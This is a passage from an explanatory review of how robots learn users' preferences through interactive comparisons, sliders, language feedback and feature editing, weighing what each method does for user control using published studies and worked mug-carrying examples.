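| Suggested pairs | 400 | – | 0.58 |
| Suggested groups | 1,209 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Groups the user picked | 690 | 0.69 | 0.92 |

The paper reports the advantages over suggested pairs as percentages, and its headline figure is a 69.34% increase in rewards from interactive comparison. But its three percentages are consistent with each other only as differences on the rescaled scale, so the 69.34% figure doesn't mean the robots earned 69% more reward.

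The last column is more relevant to control. Suggested groups did well only because they supplied so many preferences. With equal numbers of preferences, they did significantly worse than both suggested pairs and groups that the user picked. The user-picked groups also did better than suggested pairs, but not significantly (p = 0.08). The choice of movements to compare therefore affected the results, as did the number of preferences.

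However, this simulated user chose groups by looking at their true rewards, which no real person can see, and spread its comparisons evenly from the worst behaviour to the best. The experiment shows how useful well-chosen comparisons can be, but it did not test whether people would choose them.

#### Ten experts and a hopping robot

Ten people who worked with reinforcement learning then used both tools to train the hopping robot, giving 21 minutes of feedback with each. The researchers told them to prefer clips in which the robot moved to the right and, if two clips were about equal on that, the one in which it kept its body high.

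| | Pairs | Interactive groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward of the trained robot | 648 | 1,043 |
| Preferences that contradicted the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |

The average reward was 60.9% higher with groups, and participants supplied 86.7% more preferences in the same time. Seven of the ten participants trained a better robot with groups, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. Kompatscher and colleagues don't claim that the difference in reward is statistically significant.

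Nine participants felt more in control with the interactive tool, and seven were unhappy with how little control the pairs gave them. But participants rated pairs as easier to use. The participant who trained the best robot, with the interactive tool, still called it "more cognitively demanding". However, a later paper by one of the tool's designers, Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, lists lower cognitive load among the tool's benefits.

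The study also can't separate the benefit of choosing from the benefit of comparing groups, because no participants compared groups of movements without being able to choose them. In an announcement by the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence, *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, Kompatscher credits "giving people full control", but participants had only partial control. The researchers told them to follow the computer's suggestions two thirds of the time, and they found only about a third of their comparisons through the overview. They were also experts with an assigned goal and half an hour of training, so a person who has just bought a household robot may find a chart of 200 clips much less inviting.

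An earlier tool, *Interactive Reward Tuning* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), applies a similar design to the weights of a reward function. One view summarises sampled behaviours, and the other plays the ones the user selects and graphs how each unfolds over time. In simulation, the tool found the best solutions with fewer queries than the alternatives. Like the result from the simulated user above, this is weak evidence of how well real people would search.

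### What users gain by choosing, and what they miss

A user who chooses the questions can steer the robot toward what they care about, but may never ask about something else that matters. In the mug example with boxes on the table, either answer to the trade-off query makes the robot's behaviour worse for the user with weights (0.6, 0.8), who wants the mug low and far from the person. If they could choose the question, they might well ask for the height query, where picking the low trajectory helps them.

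Suppose this user keeps choosing the height query because they have noticed height, and always picks the low trajectory. The table shows the result, where 1 is the best possible reward.

| Answers to the height query | Average weights (height, distance) | Reward for this user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.25, 0.65) | 0.96 |
| 1 | (0.51, 0.55) | 0.99 |
| 3 | (0.74, 0.39) | 0.90 |
| 5 | (0.83, 0.30) | 0.83 |

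The user answers every query honestly, but after the first answer the robot's estimate of their preferences gets worse. The answer model predicts that this user will sometimes pick the high trajectory by mistake. When they never do, the robot overestimates how much height matters to them and gives distance less and less weight. A robot that could choose between the two queries would have switched to the trade-off query after the first answer, because it would expect to gain 0.35 bits of information from that query and only 0.15 from asking about height again.

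In principle, a user who knew exactly what the robot had learned could always do at least as well as the robot, since they could choose the same questions. In Mirenzi and Admoni's simulations, teachers with this knowledge needed only about half as many rounds. The simulated user who picked groups by their true rewards also did well but, like those teachers, had information that real users lack.

When Simon never asked questions, only a quarter of its teachers covered everything, although there were just six properties to consider. This is the best evidence that real people miss useful questions. The best evidence that people can choose well comes from the expert study, where participants who chose about a third of their comparisons tended to train better robots. Neither study had people choose pairs of trajectories to teach a preference of their own, so it is still unclear whether the benefit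 of letting users direct the comparisons outweighs the loss from the questions they would miss.

Sharing the choice between the user and the robot seems the most sensible approach for now. For example, the user could say which feature they want to be asked about, and the robot could pick the most informative pair that differs only in that feature. At the start of the mug example, a question about height chosen this way would yield 0.16 bits less than the trade-off query, but the user would understand its purpose. The robot could then choose the next question itself, so that distance wasn't neglected.

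How much the robot should lead probably depends on the user. Cakmak and colleagues recommend letting experts invite questions, and having the robot take more initiative with people who would otherwise give it uninformative examples. They also suspect that teachers who take charge early are reluctant to give up control later. If so, a robot has reason to ask questions early, even if it is designed to hand over most of the choice once the user knows what the robot can do.

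A user's choice of question also shows what matters to them. Someone who asks to compare two heights has shown that height matters to them, even before they answer. The standard update doesn't use this information, because it treats a query the same way whoever chose it. CLEA learns from what people choose to look at, but it uses this to build features for everyone, not to work out what a particular user wants.

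## Letting users say more than which one they prefer

Even users who choose the question can usually answer only by picking one of the movements. The robot doesn't learn from their answer why they picked it, how strongly they prefer it or what they want to stay the same. So a user who picks the low trajectory in the trade-off query just for its height also halves the weight on distance.

Researchers have tried several ways to get more information from each question, mostly so that robots learn faster. A more detailed answer can also give users more control, but only if the robot interprets it as they intended.

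### Asking which feature mattered

The obvious way to find out the reason for a choice is to ask. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, had a simulated car follow each comparison with a second question, about which feature was most responsible for the user's preference. The car assumes that people tend to name the feature that makes the biggest difference to the reward:

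P(user names feature f) ∝ exp(β_F × |w_f ψ_f|)

Here w_f is the weight of feature f, ψ_f is the difference between the two trajectories on that feature, and β_F measures how reliably people identify the right feature. The paper uses this version of the formula to estimate β_F from people's answers. Its formula for learning keeps the sign of the weight, which would mean that people hardly ever name a feature they strongly dislike. The robot multiplies this probability by the standard answer model's probability for the choice, then updates its belief as usual.

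In the mug example, suppose the user picks the low trajectory in the trade-off query and names height as the reason. The robot takes this as evidence that height matters more to them than distance, though they may mean that their answer has nothing to do with distance. With β and β_F both equal to 1, the average weights for height and distance become (0.88, 0.17), compared with (0.75, 0.33) if the user had given no reason. With boxes on the table, a user whose true weights are (0.6, 0.8) would get a reward of 0.74 from the robot's behaviour, compared with 0.87 if they had given no reason.

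For all four possible users taken together, asking for the reason still raises the expected reward after one question slightly, from 0.83 to 0.85. But it can make the side effect worse for a user who gives a reason in order to avoid it.

#### Simpler questions or better answers?

In a pilot study, people's choices were also more consistent when the car asked for a reason. Basu and colleagues estimated β at 5.65 with reasons and 1.6 for comparisons alone. If one trajectory has 0.5 more reward than the other, a user picks it about 94% of the time when asked for a reason and 69% of the time when not. Giving a reason may make people think harder about their choice, but the car also asked simpler questions when it asked for a reason, using pairs that differed in only a few features.

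In the main study, ten students answered 20 questions of each type, then compared the two resulting driving styles in ten new traffic scenes. They chose the style learned with reasons 74% of the time. They also rated the feature questions 5.9 out of 7 on average for making the car's workings more transparent. These are good results for such a small study, but they don't show how much of the benefit came from the reasons and how much from the simpler pairs.

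Letting people decline to give a reason also seems wise. In simulation, letting users skip the feature question when all the features contributed about equally raised the probability the robot assigned to weights close to the true ones from about 0.6 to at least 0.8. But this probability fell to 0.23 when the robot also accounted for possible skips in choosing its questions. Basu and colleagues suspect that volume removal, the criterion they used to choose questions, works badly with this model of the user, so the problem may not arise with information gain.

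### A slider for strength of preference

Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, replaced the buttons with a slider. Its ends stand for a strong preference for one trajectory or the other, and its middle means no preference. Apart from some random error, they assume that people place it according to this formula:

slider position = (R(A) − R(B)) / (α × D), limited to between −1 and 1

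D is the largest difference in reward between any two available trajectories for this user. The number α, between 0 and 1, describes how readily the user moves the slider to the end. At α = 0.5, they do so whenever the difference is at least half of D. The robot learns α along with the weights, because people use sliders differently.

The trade-off query shows what the slider adds. At the empty table, with α = 1, the user with weights (1, 0) moves the slider all the way toward the low trajectory, and the users with weights (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8) move it all the way toward the high one. The user with weights (0.6, 0.8) moves it only 0.14 toward the high one. With two buttons, this user has to give the same answer as either the people who strongly prefer the high trajectory or the person who cares only about height. With the slider, an answer of 0.1 toward the high trajectory raises the probability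 that the user's weights are (0.6, 0.8) from 25% to about 92%, even with the fairly large random error that the researchers assumed for real people.

The researchers simulated drivers with ten features and compared the slider with three buttons, one of them for "about equal". The table gives the alignment of the learned weights after 20 questions.

| How the robot chose questions | Three buttons | Slider |
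|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Maximum regret | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| At random | 0.64 | 0.75 |

A slider with random questions did almost as well as buttons with carefully chosen ones. A designer without enough computing power to choose good questions could therefore make up much of the loss by replacing the buttons with a slider.

The results with people were less impressive. Eighteen people in one online study and 14 in another taught a Fetch arm to serve a drink, answering ten questions with each method. The weights learned from slider answers predicted participants' later answers significantly better (p < 0.001). But in the main test, participants also gave those later answers on a slider, which may favour the slider. They didn't like the final movement significantly more, and they found the slider harder to use than the buttons (p < 0.01).

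Participants didn't find the slider significantly more expressive either, which surprised Wilde and colleagues. People may know which of two movements they prefer without having a clear sense of whether their preference is worth 0.4 or 0.7. Based on pilot tests, the researchers assumed an error with a standard deviation of 0.35, on a scale only 2 units long. They acknowledge that such a large value may mean their model of how people use the slider is wrong.

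### "Move farther from the stove"

A user who can talk to the robot can give feedback on one movement without seeing a second. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, the robot shows a movement and the user says how to improve it, for example by moving faster or staying farther from the stove. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends this work with a way of choosing which movement to show.

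The robot first has to learn what such sentences mean:

1. The researchers collect pairs of trajectories, each with a sentence describing how the second differs from the first.
2. A neural network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, φ, and a language model turns each sentence into a list of the same length, u.
3. Training adjusts both so that u points in the same direction as the change from the first trajectory to the second.

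When a user comments on a trajectory, the robot adds u to φ to represent an imaginary trajectory that follows the user's advice. It then applies the standard answer model as if the user had chosen this imaginary trajectory over the one the robot showed.

The robot also concludes that the change the user asked for is probably the one that would help most, since the user could have commented on anything. It therefore treats the comment as a choice of that change over others the user could have requested. In simulation, the robot learned better with both conclusions than with either alone.

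The second conclusion can bring back the side effect of naming a feature. A user who says "lower" may not mention distance because the mug is already far enough away. With a linear reward, the robot would treat the comment as evidence that height matters more to them than distance. The papers use a neural network for the reward. It could in principle learn that extra distance is worth little once the mug is far away, but it would need enough comments that show this.

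The robot can also misunderstand a sentence altogether. On new examples in two simulated settings, its interpretation pointed the wrong way 15 to 17% of the time. The user never sees the imaginary trajectory, so they can't check how the robot interpreted what they said.

#### Typing against clicking

Ten people taught a real robot arm to take a spoon from a hook while avoiding a pan, typing 20 comments in one session and making 20 comparisons in the other. Their average questionnaire score was 23.9% higher for comments, and they rated the movements learned from comments higher over the course of the session (p < 0.05). Each comment took 11.3% less time than a comparison, despite the typing, because people watched only one movement. Nine of the ten called comments time-efficient, while only one said this of comparisons. But eight found comparisons convenient, and six found comments convenient.

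The robot picked the movements at random in both sessions, so the study doesn't show that language is better than well-chosen comparisons. In a later study with ten people, choosing movements by information gain improved the ratings slightly, but not significantly. The robot had only 32 movements to choose from, so random selection would have shown many of the same ones.

The same system can also use a comment to pick an improved movement and show it immediately. This lets users see what their words changed, which a series of random movements doesn't. But in this mode the robot forgets earlier comments, and in simulation it sometimes cycled among good movements without reaching the best one. A robot could combine both modes by learning from every comment and showing its updated best guess after each one.

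The training data limit what users can say. Each sentence in the data describes a change in one feature chosen in advance, and the robot may not understand comments about objects it hasn't seen. Hirota and colleagues also note that people often say things like "Be careful around that stove", which leaves unclear whether the robot should move away from the stove, slow down or do both.

### Helping people see the difference

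Letting users say more is of limited use if they have missed something important in the movements. *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 12 people who had each compared 36 pairs of videos of a robot arm putting cans into bins. Some had overlooked details, such as a slight collision between a can and the table. Others weren't sure what to judge by, because they didn't know what was normal for the robot. One participant treated knocking a can over as a serious failure until he saw that the robot could still pick it up.

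FARPLS is a comparison interface designed to help with these problems. Its buttons jump to important moments, such as collisions or the highest point of the movement. For each trajectory, a chart shows the feature on which it is most unusual and how it compares with the other trajectories. The program begins with pairs that differ a lot, so users see the range of possible behaviour early. It also repeats some pairs and suggests a break if the user changes their answer.

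The researchers randomly assigned 42 people to use either FARPLS or an ordinary interface with two videos side by side. Each person judged 105 different pairs and ten repeats.

| | Ordinary interface | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% |
| Total time | 22.5 minutes | 31.3 minutes |
| Could easily establish criteria (1 to 7) | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Had enough support to compare videos (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 5.9 |
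| Might have overlooked important details (1 to 7) | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Confidence in answers (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 5.3 |

Only the first four differences are significant. People using FARPLS became more consistent without feeling much surer that they had noticed everything. The result for the ordinary interface also gives a rough idea of how often people contradict themselves when the display stays the same, which the virtual-reality study described earlier couldn't measure.

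Consistent answers can still misrepresent what people want, though. FARPLS highlights the same unusual feature each time a pair appears, so people may repeat their answer because the chart draws their attention to that feature again, even if they care more about something else. The movements in the pairs it shows first are also easier to tell apart, which makes them easier to judge the same way twice. The evaluation measured answers and opinions, so it doesn't show whether a robot trained with FARPLS would behave more as its user wants.

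### Telling people what to look at

FARPLS highlights whatever is unusual about a trajectory. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, published in October 2026, Merker, Walker and Bobu have the robot direct the user's attention to whatever it still needs to learn. The user first gives some demonstrations, which the robot uses to sort the features into three groups:

- **Well taught:** the demonstrations are consistent enough to trust. The robot keeps what it learned about these weights.
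- **Unclear:** the feature matters, but the demonstrations handle it inconsistently. The robot discards what it learned and treats all values of the weight as equally plausible, within the usual length limit.
- **Irrelevant:** a language model judges that a typical person wouldn't consider the feature. The robot assumes that the weight is close to zero.

The paper calls the resulting belief an informed prior. The robot then chooses questions by information gain. Nearly all its uncertainty is now about the unclear features, so it mostly shows pairs of movements that differ in those. It also tells the user which feature it is uncertain about and asks them to focus on it.

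#### An answer model with attention

If the user does as the robot asks, the answer provides evidence only about that feature. Merker and colleagues therefore give every feature its own β:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₁w₁ψ₁ + β₂w₂ψ₂ + …)))

If all the βs are equal, this model is the same as the standard answer model. If a feature's β is zero, the robot assumes the user ignored that feature. When the robot asks about one unclear feature, it sets the β of every other feature to zero.

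The table shows how much this matters. In each row, the user picks the low trajectory in the trade-off query. The last column gives the resulting reward for a user with weights (0.6, 0.8) when there are boxes on the table.

| What the robot assumes | Average weights (height, distance) | Reward for this user |
|---|---|---|
| The user considered both features | (0.75, 0.33) | 0.87 |
| The user considered both, and height mattered most | (0.88, 0.17) | 0.74 |
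| The user considered only height | (0.51, 0.55) | 0.99 |

When the robot sets the β for distance to zero, the trade-off query becomes the height query, which affects the weight for distance much less. Of these methods, the attention model therefore comes closest to letting users say what should stay the same.

This method works only if people follow the instruction. Suppose the robot asks this user to focus on height, but they pick the high trajectory because it is farther from the person. The robot infers that they probably want the mug high up, and the average weight on height falls to −0.13. The user's reward would be 0.70, compared with 0.77 if the robot had assumed they considered both features.

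#### What happened in simulation

The researchers tested the method with a simulated arm that carried either a utensil past a stove or a cup of coffee past a laptop. Each scene had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones, and the simulated teacher neglected one or two of the relevant ones in its demonstrations. The researchers measured the true reward of the movements the robot ranked highest. Without explanations, the informed prior beat the standard method by 13.0% on average after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one version of the stove task.

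If the robot wrongly sorts a well-taught feature into the unclear group, it throws away good information and has to ask for it again.

When one feature was unclear, explanations helped at first, but the robot's behaviour then got worse as it asked more questions. Merker and colleagues attribute this to the limit on the length of the weight vector, which also caused the side effect of the height query. The robot starts with an average weight of zero on the unclear feature, so as the robot learns that this feature matters, the other weights shrink. For example, if the robot learns that the weight on height is 0.9, the weight on distance can be at most about 0.44, however clearly the user demonstrated that distance matters.

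The answers can't correct this, because the user judges only the unclear feature. The robot learns from them that the user wants the mug low, but not how much distance the user would give up for it. The researchers suggest widening the user's focus as the robot learns, but leave this to future work.

#### What happened with people

Twelve people taught the simulated coffee robot, with and without the informed prior and with and without explanations. They answered ten questions in each of two tasks, one where the distance to the laptop was unclear and one where the distance to the person was unclear. The informed prior and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001), by similar amounts, and the robot learned best with both.

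Explanations also made the questions significantly easier to answer (p = 0.002) and their purpose easier to understand (p = 0.026). The table shows how the explanations affected workload and which versions people preferred.

| Starting belief | Explanations | Workload (0 to 100) | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Informed prior | No | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Standard | Yes | 17.6 | 2.17 |
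| Informed prior | Yes | 17.2 | 2.08 |

The reduction in workload was statistically significant, but the differences in rank were not (p = 0.23). Some participants liked knowing what to look at. One participant wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others, and another "liked balancing" the features personally. The discomfort of these two matches the problem in the simulations, because the robot wasn't asking them about the balance.

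The explanations had no significant effect on a scale the paper calls expression (p = 0.11). This is weak evidence about whether people could say what they wanted, because the scale's two statements were about the questions, namely that they covered important parts of the task and that some were wasted on things that didn't matter.

Explanations seem to have helped real people more than simulated ones. In simulation, adding explanations to the standard belief eventually made the robot learn less well than without them. With people, the same combination was clearly better after ten questions. This is likely because the simulated users considered every feature equally unless the robot told them otherwise, while people probably overlooked some.

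The study also made the explanations unusually easy to follow. The researchers told participants to keep the mug away from the laptop, so when the robot asked them to focus on the laptop, they only had to pick the movement that kept the mug farther from it. The researchers gave the robot the correct groups of features, too. People teaching their own preferences would have to work out how much the laptop mattered to them, and the robot might ask about the wrong thing.

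### Changing the features themselves

None of these methods helps a user whose robot lacks the feature they care about, such as the laptop under the mug's path. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), another paper from October, lets users change the robot's list of features by talking to it. The method, FLEX, uses a language model to make up to three kinds of edit after each correction:

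- **Add** a missing feature. "Don't spill coffee on my laptop" adds the distance to the laptop.
- **Generalise** a feature that is too narrow. The distance to the laptop becomes the distance to any electronic device.
- **Mask** a feature that doesn't matter, such as the distance to a bowl.

The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations. The method doesn't depend on how the robot learns them, so comparisons could do this instead.

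#### Did corrections change what people wanted kept?

In this study, twelve people used FLEX and two alternatives to correct a simulated robot arm, with five typed corrections per method. They rated whether the robot had wrongly changed its understanding of things they didn't want changed, whether it still did the other parts of the task correctly, and whether it had spoiled parts that were already right.

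FLEX scored significantly better on these three statements together than a method that could only add features (p = 0.047). Its lead over a method that starts with a long list of features and removes the irrelevant ones was not significant (p = 0.074). Participants also thought FLEX understood their intentions better than either alternative did.

In a more direct test, the researchers simulated a series of five corrections and, after each one, checked the robot's behaviour in all five scenes, including the earlier ones. FLEX learned the right behaviour after one or two corrections and kept it, while the alternatives got worse as corrections accumulated. The results were similar when they used the participants' real corrections together with expert demonstrations on a physical arm.

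However, users can judge only the changes they see. In one scene, a phone lay so close to the laptop that a robot avoiding the laptop also avoided the phone. The user would be satisfied, even though the robot had no feature for phones. The mistake appeared only in the next scene, where the phone was on its own. Participants' ratings can't show whether a correction caused such hidden changes.

The language model makes mistakes too. When the researchers tested each kind of edit separately, it was wrong in 8.6% of trials for adding, 5.7% for generalising and 3.8% for masking. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would contain at least one error. Generalising also means guessing what the user would want for objects they didn't mention. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges that the language model handles common preferences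 well but does poorly on unusual ones. FLEX also doesn't account for how much a feature matters, so "stay even further away from the laptop" doesn't increase the weight on a laptop feature the robot already has.

### Which parts of control improve

The table judges each method by the four abilities that make up user control.

| Method | Knowing what the robot has learned | Foreseeing what an answer will change | Expressing a change | Deciding what to ask and when to stop |
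|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking which feature mattered | Perhaps slightly | Untested | Yes | No |
| Slider | No | Untested | Yes, though users didn't feel this | No |
| Comparative language | Only if the robot shows its best guess | Untested | Yes, for features in the training data | Partly, since users choose what to comment on |
| FARPLS | No | Untested | Partly, by making answers more consistent | No |
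| Explained questions | Partly, since users learn what is unclear | Untested | Yes, for one feature at a time | No |
| Editing features by language | Partly, since users see the current movement | Untested | Yes, including missing features | Partly, since users choose what to correct |

Most of the progress is in what users can express. Explained questions may even reduce the user's say over what the robot asks, because the robot chooses both which movements to show and which feature the user should judge.

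Richer answers may make it harder for users to predict what an answer will change. If a user picks the low trajectory and gives its height as the reason, the robot could leave the weight on distance at 0.55 or reduce it to 0.17, depending on how it uses that reason. The user would need to know the robot's answer model to predict which.

A simple change to the attention model could let users say which features their answer was about, instead of having the robot tell them which feature to judge. The robot would then set the βs for the other features to zero. The user who picks the low trajectory could tick "height" and leave "distance" blank, while someone who wanted to balance the two could tick both. The length limit would still cause some side effects, but users would have a direct way to say what their answer shouldn't change.
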